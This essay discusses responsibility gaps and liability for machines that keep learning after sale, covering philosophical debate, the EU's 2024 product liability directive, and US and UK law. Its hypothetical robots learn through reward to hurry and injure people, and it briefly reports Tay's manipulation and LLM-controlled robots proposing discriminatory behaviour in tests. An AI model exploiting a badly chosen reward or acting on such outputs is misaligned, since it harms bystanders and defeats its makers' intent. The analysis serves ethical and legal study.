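Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether a program that rewrites itself could become so independent that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They imagine an agent controlled by a table. If nothing can modify the table, which is roughly the case for a frozen machine, the designer is fully responsible for the agent's behaviour. They hold that the designer retains "strong moral responsibility" even if the agent can modify the whole table and has something like learning and intentions. One natural reason to agree is that the agent's ability to modify the table is part of the design.

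In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), Johnson and Noorman argue that any responsibility gap would result from human decisions rather than the complexity of the technology. People will have decided to trust a learning algorithm without knowing how it would behave, and to do without any practice for assigning responsibility. This establishes that somebody chose to deploy the machine, but not that the choice was wrong, which blame also requires.

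*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) supplies the missing condition that a gap can open only where nobody was careless or malicious. In its example, an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle and releases it without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control the vehicle or predict its behaviour precisely, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. She would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high and ignored it. Those who believe in the gap must therefore either claim that a machine's autonomy excuses even negligence, which is extremely implausible, or admit that it does not and explain what it does excuse. Königs thinks they have not explained this.

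In the hallway case, the company was negligent if it rewarded speed, tested the robot only with people who had got used to it and never asked what would happen with a stranger. Parents who saw the robot speeding up and did nothing were also negligent, though less so. But suppose the company had capped the robot's speed near people, tested it with strangers, warned buyers and provided a rollback to an earlier version, and the robot still hurt a visitor in a way no competent person would have thought of. It is then hard to see who deserves blame. Even the Cambridge chapter, which argues against the gap, accepts that one may exist where the consequences are unforeseeable.

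This seems to answer Königs's challenge. A gap occurs when people release a learning machine with due care and for good reason, and it causes a kind of harm they could not reasonably have foreseen. It is less clear why such a case deserves a special name. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a reply by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everybody took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller think some harm without a culprit is acceptable if a new technology reduces the total risk and also minimises the risk to each person involved, with as low a tolerance for failure as is feasible.

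Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comes close to begging the question. Society has standards of reasonable care for bridges, but the dispute is over whether it can have them for machines whose behaviour emerges from learning and depends on makers, programmers and users together. They seem to be right, and their point makes the dispute easier to resolve. Until there is some agreement about what care in releasing a learning machine consists of, nobody can easily tell a blameless maker from a negligent one, which benefits careless makers.

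Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, rejects the appeal to negligence altogether. He argues that nothing connects a truly autonomous robot's decisions to the people who built it, so if one spontaneously murdered somebody, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, Disney or the Taliban had built it. He has a good reply to Demirtas, who compares an AI that unexpectedly malfunctions to an arrow that a soldier shoots with all reasonable precautions and that happens to kill someone. Champagne replies that the harder case is an AI that can "unexpectedly *function*". That describes the hallway case well, since the robot was fetching the tea quickly, as its reward encouraged. But the rest of his argument fits the case badly, because a learning robot's behaviour depends heavily on the reward, training data and limits its makers chose, so it matters a great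 deal who they were. Champagne himself says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions in his sense.

### Four things that can go missing

The neighbour may want more than someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four connected problems, of which Matthias described one, the culpability gap.

Another is a gap in moral accountability, by which they mean people's ability to explain their actions and reasons to each other. The neighbour asks why the robot ran her down, and neither the parents nor the engineers can tell her. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program has the same trouble explaining her diagnoses to patients. Public accountability is the version that applies to officials. If a city council had sent the robot to help an elderly resident, the council would owe the public an explanation, but it might be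 unable to give one if a private supplier kept the software secret. Some American states had this problem when contractors could not or would not explain failures in the software that allocated welfare benefits.

The last gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. A manager may believe that her job is to make the robot useful and that someone else is responsible for preventing injuries. Or she may know her duty but lack the training or courage to resist pressure from her superiors.

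Learning is only one source of these gaps. Trade secrets and outsourcing can make it as hard for a victim to get an explanation as a neural network can. Different gaps also need different remedies. A log of every change in the robot's policy might help someone explain the accident without making anyone more blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust proposals that rely on explainable software or new liability rules alone. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people, institutions and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and the people in it can do their part.

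Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that all these distinctions will confuse matters, because after an injury people want a straightforward answer about who is accountable. They may be right about what happens after an injury, but for a decision about release, active responsibility is arguably the most important of the four, because it is the one people can act on before the neighbour falls.

### Does a gap matter?

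Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap to close. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Tigard holds that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can already deal with new technologies, while Köhler compares using an autonomous machine to using a trained dog and treats the hard cases as accidents. Königs allows that gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. One objection is that people who escape blame have no reason to be careful. He replies that careless people do not escape blame, so people still have a reason to be careful.

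Champagne finds this position incoherent. He says that anyone who admits there is a responsibility gap has already admitted a problem, as with a calamity. Königs anticipated something like this objection in a footnote, where he says that if gaps are problematic by definition, he would simply deny that they exist. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "responsibility gap" means. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow anyone to bear and how much someone should bear according to strong intuitions. This definition leaves open whether to revise the theories or the intuitions. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*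 (2026), the announcement of a workshop in Erlangen, lists further gaps in achievement, meaningfulness and authorship.

According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the responsibility gap is really a control gap, which occurs when a machine poses more risk than is morally tolerable. On this view, any harm caused by a machine below that threshold is an accident for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues still has to answer for a wrong she commits. That is true, but she is a person who can be blamed, unlike the machine.

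For decisions about release, the idea of a control gap is probably more useful than that of a responsibility gap, because engineers can reduce a risk but cannot make someone morally responsible for the harm. Someone must still decide which risks are tolerable. A robot's risk to the public as a whole could be well below the tolerable limit even if the robot is dangerous to elderly visitors.

People may still want retribution when no one deserves it, a mismatch Danaher named the "retribution gap". He is stricter than most about who deserves it, and Königs reports that he does not regard mere negligence as sufficient for retributive blame. If he is right, the retribution gap is wider than the responsibility gap, and even the careless company in the hallway case would not be a proper target. Citing Danaher, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people may look for a scapegoat.

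The Cambridge chapter argues that society could manage without someone to blame, because the purposes of blame can be met in other ways. A programmer can often prevent further harm by repairing the machine, without anyone being punished, and there are other ways to affirm the victim's dignity, such as a funeral. The point about prevention is good, although it assumes that somebody notices the fault and has a duty to fix it. The funeral is less convincing, because it honours the dead without acknowledging that anyone wronged them, and the neighbour with the broken hip presumably wants more than a gesture of sympathy.

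### Many hands and the nearest human

Responsibility can also seem to vanish when too many people share it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can arise without a learning machine. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. The Cambridge chapter uses the disaster to distinguish this problem from Matthias's. Several people were responsible for the disaster, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each bore. In a true responsibility gap, even an investigator with perfect information would find nobody responsible.

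Learning machines can worsen the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car that involves a driver, a carmaker, a software company, perhaps another company that supplies the machine learning, many other drivers whose trips provide data, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licences. If a fleet of robots shares what it learns, the operators of all the other robots are involved too. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the whole responsibility gap reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible, but this seems too hasty. In Königs's example, one person designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle, which deliberately excludes the problem of many hands. If she had been careful and the harm unforeseeable,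 there would still be nobody to blame.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for AI agents may become too diffuse to be effective. But the philosopher Noh proposes distributing responsibility among developers, operators, users and, in some cases, the AI systems, according to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*. Noh also has evidence that ordinary people already assign responsibility across networks of humans and machines, according to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026). However, the fact that people do this is weak evidence that it is fair. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke point to the risk that sharing responsibility among everyone leaves nobody answerable.

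*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the gap a "mirage" and holds designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for checking what it does. On this account, AI concentrates human responsibility instead of diluting it. Assigning duties this way would help the neighbour more than a general statement that everyone shares the blame, but only if the people named can carry out their duties.

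The person closest to an accident often takes the blame, even if they had little real control over the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The father is easy to blame in this way because he gave the last order, he was at home and there was a stop button. The company can easily say that he should have been watching. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* describes a similar shift with chatbots, where blaming irresponsible users distracts from missing safeguards such as effective age checks.

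The same suspicion applies to some of the philosophical work. The Cambridge chapter calls the user the "most obvious culprit". That description may fit a commander who has trained for years with the weapon she deploys, but the father knew less about the robot than almost anyone else involved.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also hold the user responsible, on principle. They argue that society grants freedom of action only to those who can recognise the same freedom in others and face blame when they violate it. A robot cannot do this, so it acts only under its user's right to freedom, and the user answers for what it does. This settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong, and they expect it to push companies indirectly towards safer machines. But it appears to blame a careful father for a habit of the robot's that he could not have foreseen. They reject a rival proposal because it makes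 a scapegoat of whoever holds high office, but it is not obvious that making a scapegoat of the user is any fairer.

### Would a gap count against release?

Matthias did not think anyone is morally responsible when a learning machine causes harm. But he considered it unrealistic to give up such machines, and called for changes in moral practice and legislation. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued against deploying autonomous weapons because no one could be blamed for the harm they cause. Others have since used the same reasoning to argue for broader prohibitions.

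The possibility of harm for which nobody is responsible is not enough to forbid a technology, since that would also rule out bridges. The stronger objection to learning machines is that people can choose how large this responsibility gap will be. If a person must approve each update, the neighbour can ask whoever approved the robot's current version what she checked. If the robot instead updates itself during use, there is no such person to ask, and a company that prefers this design should be able to explain how the household benefits. A gap therefore counts against release to the extent that the makers could reasonably have avoided it. The benefits of constant learning probably outweigh the gap for a lift that occasionally strands a passenger, but that case is much harder to make for a robot that moves quickly among strangers.

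New practices can also shrink the gap. Johnson and Noorman want people to assign responsibilities early in development, before design decisions make some assignments impossible. Their example is a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote care. The engineers have to make sure the robot is adequately tested, the hospital has to train the staff who operate and maintain it, and whoever buys it has to check that it will not conflict with the hospital's procedures. They also mention building in a recorder so that investigators can reconstruct how an accident happened.

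People could also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a human accept blame in advance for whatever a robot does, and *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone could take responsibility for harm just by saying so. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the advance version scapegoating. They have a point if the volunteer has no power over the robot, but an executive who can stop its release is in a different position. Once she has agreed to answer for the robot, she has a strong reason to look into the risks before approving its release. If she approves it without looking, she is to blame in the ordinary way.

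## Who must pay when a machine that has changed since its sale injures someone?

An injured person needs money for treatment whether or not anyone deserves blame. Suppose a family buys a home robot that keeps learning after it is sold and earns reward for finishing kitchen chores quickly. When it arrives, it carries pans slowly and holds them level. Over several weeks it learns to carry them twice as fast and to take a shortcut behind the dining chairs. One evening a guest pushes back her chair. The robot brakes in time to avoid her, but the boiling water in the pan keeps moving and scalds her arm.

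### Fault, risk and defect

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) sets out three ways the guest could seek compensation. Under fault liability, she must prove that somebody injured her deliberately or carelessly, which means showing what care that person owed her and that he failed to take it. Under strict liability, anyone who uses a dangerous object or does something risky for his own purposes is liable for the harm that results, so the guest has to prove only that the risk led to her injury. Under product liability, she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless.

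Product liability traditionally concerns defects present when the product went on sale. This works well for a kettle with bad wiring, but how it applies to the robot depends on what counts as the product. If the product is a robot that carries pans slowly, nothing was wrong with it at the time of sale and the maker owes nothing. Makers would then escape liability for almost anything their machines learn. If the product is a machine that can teach itself to rush about with boiling water, it was arguably defective from the start, and nearly every harmful habit could count as a flaw in the original design.

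### The European Union's new rules

Under the EU's 1985 product liability law, a maker was not liable if the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Robots already on the market by then remain under the old rules.

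The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. That ability matters because, according to the preamble, a maker who designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

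The preamble only guides interpretation. Read literally, it would make the maker pay whenever the robot's behaviour was unexpected and harmful, but the binding article is weaker. To find the robot defective, a court must weigh its ability to learn alongside its instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users, and conclude that it was not safe enough. A robot that spills soup about as often as a careful person does may not be defective.

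The directive is stricter about when the defect arose. A maker can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless it comes from software within the maker's control. A maker keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates, and the preamble mentions machine-learning algorithms alongside updates as a source of later defects. Showing that the kitchen robot learned to hurry in the family's home therefore does little to help its maker. The rule should also help the guest if the habit began with another robot in a fleet. The guest would not need to find out which robot learned it first, because the maker's own system passed it on.

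Learning can also change a machine so much that the law treats it as a new product. Where safety law sets no threshold for such a "substantial modification", the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that continuous learning can cause a substantial modification. The injured person normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period.

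If the maker's risk assessment predicted that the robot might learn to carry pans faster, the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the maker will then struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

If the maker is outside the EU, the guest can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim from the company that stored and shipped the robot. A shop may have to pay if she asks it who supplied the robot and it cannot tell her within a month. The directive forbids contract terms that limit liability to the injured person, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. An operating manual therefore shifts much less responsibility to the user than Matthias supposed.

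### What the guest must prove

Fernández Llorca and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre name four features of some AI systems that make it hard to prove what caused an injury. The systems learn statistical associations rather than causes, are opaque, are unpredictable, and may continue to learn. The number of companies and people involved with a single robot adds to the difficulty.

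The researchers asked what difficulties an expert witness would face even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. They conclude from cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education that the law needs to lighten the victim's burden of proof. A robot that learns in the field is also harder to investigate, because it may no longer behave as it did at the time of the accident when an expert examines it.

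Under the new directive, the guest must still prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The robot is a less clear case because nothing in it broke.

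The most useful presumption for the guest applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that the robot was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of her injury. The European Parliament and Council list machine learning as one source of such complexity and do not require her to explain how the AI system works. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

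In the kitchen example, causation is easy to prove because everyone saw the robot brake and the water spill. The defect is harder to prove, but the injured woman's lawyer may not need to analyze the neural network. A record showing that the robot's speed with full pans doubled in six weeks would be strong evidence. But the maker has to disclose only evidence it has, and if the robot overwrites its old policy every night and the maker keeps no copy, it may have nothing to hand over. A maker could therefore benefit from keeping poor records, except where the law requires a log and presumes a defect if the log is missing.

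### The defence that nobody could have known

A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a maker's own ignorance is not enough.

This defence probably won't excuse makers routinely, even if Matthias is right that nobody can predict in detail what a learning machine will do, because discovering a defect is much easier than predicting an action. Nobody could have foreseen the short cut behind the family's chairs. But engineers have long known that machines exploit badly chosen rewards, and a few trials with a full pan would have shown what happens when a hurrying robot brakes. The defence is more plausible when the harm depends on a combination of learned habits that no competent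 tester would have thought to try.

The defence may also weaken over time. According to the preamble, the relevant knowledge is what was accessible while the product was within the maker's control. If one robot in a fleet scalds somebody in March, the maker can hardly plead ignorance when another does the same in June. The article itself is less clear, since it refers to knowledge at the time of sale *or* during the period of control, and courts will have to decide which applies.

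Member states may also exclude the defence. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. Hungary restricts it for medicines. A state could exclude it for home robots too, but would have to show that this serves the public interest and is proportionate.

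### Which countries are ready

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline. In the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

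Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. A guest scalded in Vienna in January might have to sue under the old Austrian law, although the courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have helped people who sue over somebody's fault, for instance by letting courts presume that a proven breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. It would have helped the guest most against a careless owner or operator, since the product liability rules already help her against the maker.

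In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules to return. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk", not innovation. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The charger comparison is a better argument for product liability, which Europe is keeping, than for the directive it withdrew. The critics have a stronger case about testing, because the product liability rules exempt a maker that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes growing concern about AI systems that cause harm before commercial release.

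### American and British law

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many states treat a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think victims may sometimes be unable to prove this when the product is a complex AI system. They also cite a 1957 American case in which the court excused a driver who had hit a pedestrian, remarking that a human driver is not a mechanical robot. Following the law professor David Vladeck, they take this to imply that courts should judge an autonomous car by the safety of the product, not by a driver's standard of care. But the remark was about a human driver, so it is weak support for that conclusion.

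American juries can divide the loss between a manufacturer and a driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in Florida, and held the driver, who had been using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, two-thirds responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not settle who pays when a machine has no human supervisor, because drivers using Autopilot were supposed to keep watching the road. The case also did not depend on anything the car had learned since its sale.

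Britain has a simpler arrangement for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or work out when it changed. The insurer, which has far more money and expertise for such a dispute, can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires every authorised self-driving car to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Neither Act covers other kinds of machine, such as kitchen robots.

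### The scalded guest in Munich and Houston

If the family lives in Munich and bought the robot in January 2027, the guest can claim from the maker under Germany's new law. She must show that a robot which hurries past seated people with open pans of boiling water is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. She can ask the court to order disclosure of the robot's speed records. If the technology makes the defect too hard to prove, she need only show that a defect is likely. She should have a good chance of winning. She could also claim from the family, but only by proving that they were careless, for example because they kept using the robot after seeing it spill water.

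If the family lives in Houston, Texas law requires her to prove that there was a safer alternative design that was feasible when the robot left the maker's control and would have significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the robot's usefulness. Her lawyer would do better to focus on the missing limit on what the robot could learn, such as a fixed top speed when carrying hot liquids, than on the learned habit, which did not exist when the robot left the maker's control. She has wide powers in American courts to demand the maker's documents, but she has no equivalent of the European presumption for technically difficult cases and will probably need an expert witness.

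Now suppose the father taught the robot to hurry by praising it whenever it cleared the table quickly. In Munich, someone else's part in causing the accident does not reduce the maker's liability to the guest. If her losses come to €100,000 and the robot was defective, she can claim the whole sum from the maker, which may then seek a contribution from the father. The robot was probably defective if an owner could teach it to hurry through ordinary praise, since makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse.

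In Houston, the jury would assign each of them a percentage of the responsibility. If it held the father 60 per cent responsible and the maker 40 per cent, the maker would owe $40,000 of a $100,000 loss. The guest would have to recover the rest from the father or his home insurer. A Texas defendant becomes liable for the whole amount only if its share is more than half.

The result changes in both places if the father installed unofficial software to remove a speed limit. The maker could then argue that its own product was safe, and the guest might have a claim only against the father. If the father is scalded instead, his own fault can reduce what he recovers. Under the European rules, the fault of anyone he is responsible for can also reduce it, and that may include a child who taught the robot to race.

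### Does paying for harm prevent it?

Compensation comes after the injury and cannot undo it. Liability without fault also lets a company pay without anyone establishing whether somebody acted wrongly. Marino and Tamburrini distinguish responsibility for past harm from responsibility for what happens next, and they want scientists, engineers and the wider public to help decide in advance which kinds of damage society can sustain. A lawsuit about one scalded arm is a poor substitute for that decision, although disclosure may at least give the guest an explanation of what happened.

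The usual reply is that a company which expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. It has no financial reason, though, to take precautions that cost more than the damages they avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that one kitchen robot in 10,000 scalds someone each year and that each case costs the maker €50,000. The expected cost is €5 per robot per year, so a speed limit that prevents the scalds is worth adding if it costs the maker less than that. If slower robots sell badly and the limit costs €20 per robot in lost profit, the maker earns more by leaving it out and paying the victims.

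Insurers can apply pressure earlier, because they set their price before anyone gets hurt. An insurer could charge less for robots with gated updates, or refuse to cover those that learn in the field. But to price the risk well, it needs a record of past claims, which a new kind of machine does not have. Even last year's claims are a poor guide to a robot that has changed since. The directive does not require makers to carry insurance. If a young robot company goes bankrupt, member states may, but need not, compensate its victims through a special scheme.

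The new rules may be attracting companies' attention. The law firm Reed Smith, for example, advises clients to decide who is responsible for safety updates, document how they respond to vulnerabilities and review their insurance. This advice is not evidence of fewer injuries, and no court can yet have applied the rules to a home robot.

A maker that can update a robot remains liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by a missing safety update. This gives makers a good reason to look after robots already in people's homes, but it may also encourage them to end support early, because the directive does not require them to provide updates. A maker that gave up its access to the robot might still be liable for the learning algorithm it supplied, but it could no longer roll the robot back to the version that carried pans slowly.

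## What is the case against releasing self-learning machines?

Critics think it is wrong to release a machine that keeps learning, even if the people it injures are compensated. In the strongest version of their argument, a machine that moves among people can injure them gravely if it is heavy, fast or carrying something dangerous, and nobody can foresee in detail what it will learn there. The people in its way include guests, children and passers-by who never agreed to the risk, and if it hurts them, there may be nobody they can fairly blame. Society might accept all this if it badly needed machines that learn on the job, but a machine that stopped learning before its release would bring most of the same benefits.

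No single claim in that argument would justify a ban. Ladders cause grave injuries, nobody can foresee everything a puppy will learn, and every driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. The argument supports a ban only when all its claims are true of the same machine. It also can't justify banning everything, because one of its claims is that frozen machines are good enough.

### Four possible bans

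A critic could want to forbid any of four things, and each ban depends on different facts.

| What the ban forbids | What stays legal | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| All machines that learned their behaviour | Machines that follow rules people wrote | Tests cannot make even a frozen machine safe enough, and hand-written programs can do the important jobs |
| Learning in the field | Frozen machines and gated updates | An unchecked change can cause grave harm, and checked machines are nearly as useful |
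| Use in some settings, such as homes, care or public roads | The same machines elsewhere | People there are especially easy to hurt, or cannot keep away from the machine |
| Any release before standards exist | Whatever meets the standards later | Good standards are missing but achievable, and waiting for them costs less than the harm it prevents |

These objections all hold without the worry about blame. A machine that maims people is objectionable even if somebody is clearly at fault. But the worry strengthens the case against letting machines learn in the field, because no person then approves the changes.

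If Matthias is right that learning machines are unpredictable in principle, waiting will not make them predictable, and a moratorium "until we know what they will do" is a permanent ban. Someone who wants a temporary halt has to ask for something engineers could deliver, such as an agreed test or a proven limit on force.

### Does anyone want to ban everything that has learned?

Hardly anyone defends a total ban. Rousi (2022) comes closest in *With Clear Intention*, calling the idea of developing and releasing self-learning machinery in any society "absurd". Her unusual argument is that learning requires intentionality, which she links closely to consciousness, so a machine that truly learned would have its own emotions and concerns. People would then have to regard it much as they regard other citizens, and she asks whether making it obey would amount to slavery.

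On this view, a robot that gathers data through sensors and processes it by programmed rules is not necessarily learning. Her objection therefore probably does not apply to the galloping dog, the lift or the robot fleets, although she also lists self-driving cars among the learning machines now entering society, which is hard to reconcile with her definition. Her argument gives little reason to keep existing robots off the market. It also does not address the harm that worries most critics, since a child knocked over by a robot is hurt just as much if the robot acquired the habit unconsciously.

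There is better evidence for distrusting learned behaviour in general. Lindahl (2025) reported on tests of robots controlled by large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Every model failed, and the researchers, from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, judged such robots unsafe for general-purpose use in the real world. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, one model proposed that a robot should show "disgust" on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. These failures don't depend on a robot learning after its release, so preventing such learning is not enough to make a machine safe.

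But the researchers called for regular risk assessments rather than a ban on such models. They say that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in sensitive settings such as care, homes and factories. That would still allow a learned system supervised by something more dependable. Their verdict is also limited to the models of 2025.

A more philosophical argument for a wide ban concerns trust. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that people can trust a robot with ethically important choices only if they have repeatedly had good experience with its decisions, and if those decisions are predictable and can be explained afterwards. A robot that changes how it chooses may make decisions that are neither predictable nor explainable. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to what people wrote to it on Twitter, where users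 soon manipulated it into making racist and sexist remarks. They also point out that a robot could make the best available choice and still lose people's trust if the choice looked wrong and nobody could follow its reasons.

If trust requires predictable, explainable decisions, many machines that stop learning before release fail the test too. Alaieri and Vellino's other example is AlphaGo, a program that trained on a large number of human games before it played the Go champion Lee Se-dol. Even its developers had trouble explaining some of its mistakes and some of its best moves, and those moves were hard to explain whether or not the program learned anything during the match.

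The requirement seems too strict, though. A passenger can trust a taxi driver without predicting every lane change or hearing a reason for each one, as long as she can predict that the driver will not mount the pavement. Alaieri and Vellino reach a similar conclusion. They recommend a hybrid robot that keeps learning from experience, but within fixed rules that predictably prevent catastrophic choices. On this view, trust is a reason to forbid machines whose limits can change, but not all machines that learn.

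Dalcher points out in *Rise of the robots* that people often base trust on a record of reliability, which a new system doesn't have. He calls it dangerous to adopt the maxim "trust until proven otherwise". Makers should establish trust before release. This is harder when a machine learns in the field, because a year of good behaviour is a record of earlier versions of the machine.

The main objection to the widest ban is that society would lose the benefits of learning machines. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to do without them, since tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that someone can verify, and most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. His cancer-detecting program is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, where the alternative to an imperfect machine may be no diagnosis. Vallor and Bekey similarly note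 that human error already causes much grievous harm in driving and medicine. If human drivers cause more deaths than a machine would, keeping the machine off the road makes people less safe.

A majority's desire for a technology does not make it right to impose it on everyone else, so Matthias's appeal to what citizens will accept is weaker than he suggests. The argument about lives is stronger, and I don't see how anyone could defend a ban on all learning machines against it.

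Neither point is a strong argument for letting machines keep learning after release. A diagnostic program can stop learning before a hospital installs it, and a driverless taxi can save lives even if its driving policy changes only after review.

### People who never agreed

Vallor and Bekey ask whether it is ethical to let people on public roads become "unwitting test subjects" for a driverless car's training. Tesla's customers accept some risk in exchange for the latest technology, but pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to any, and the company profits if the tests go well. Vallor and Bekey also ask whether a future robot medic that has done well in simulations and controlled tests should keep refining its skills on earthquake victims. Its errors could endanger them further, but the experience might help it save many more people later.

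A utilitarian, who judges an action by its total effect on everyone's well-being, may well accept letting a machine learn in the field, but this depends on the alternative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mature driverless car would save ten lives a month, and that ten people die while it learns in the field. If updates are instead checked before release, only two people die during the learning, but the mature car arrives a month later, so ten people die whom it would have saved, making twelve deaths in total. If the checks delay the car by only two weeks, the total falls to about seven, and checking updates is clearly better. A utilitarian therefore has no general reason to favour learning in the field, but does have a good reason to make the checks faster.

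According to Vallor and Bekey, a Kantian would regard such sacrifices as fundamentally immoral. Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. A self-learning car that tries an uncertain manoeuvre near a pedestrian exposes her to extra danger in order to gain information. Ordinary drivers also endanger pedestrians for their own convenience, but that danger is a side effect of another purpose, such as making a delivery.

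The Kantian objection is that trial-and-error learning in public uses people merely as a means, by putting them at risk so that a machine can learn. A taxi that drives by a fixed policy and records the trip does not do this, because people nearby face the same risk whether or not anyone keeps the recording. The objection is therefore strong against experimenting among people but weak against collecting data from trips that would have happened anyway.

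Society already lets human learners make mistakes among the public, and defenders can cite this as a precedent. Teenagers learn to drive on real roads, and junior surgeons learn on real patients. The comparison is fair, but it supports less freedom than defenders might hope, because a learner driver usually has someone beside her who can intervene, and she has to pass a test before she drives alone. Society also has no other way of producing drivers, whereas a robot can practise on a simulated copy of the terrain. And a fleet that shares its learning can spread one robot's bad habit to all the others, a risk that a single learner driver doesn't pose.

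Part of the disagreement comes from how people weigh risks. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that an individual facing a single choice may reasonably be risk-averse and give extra weight to the worst outcome. For a designer or regulator who controls thousands of similar choices, Thoma argues, the only reasonable approach is to be risk-neutral, weighing each outcome strictly by its probability, because this almost certainly gives better results over many choices.

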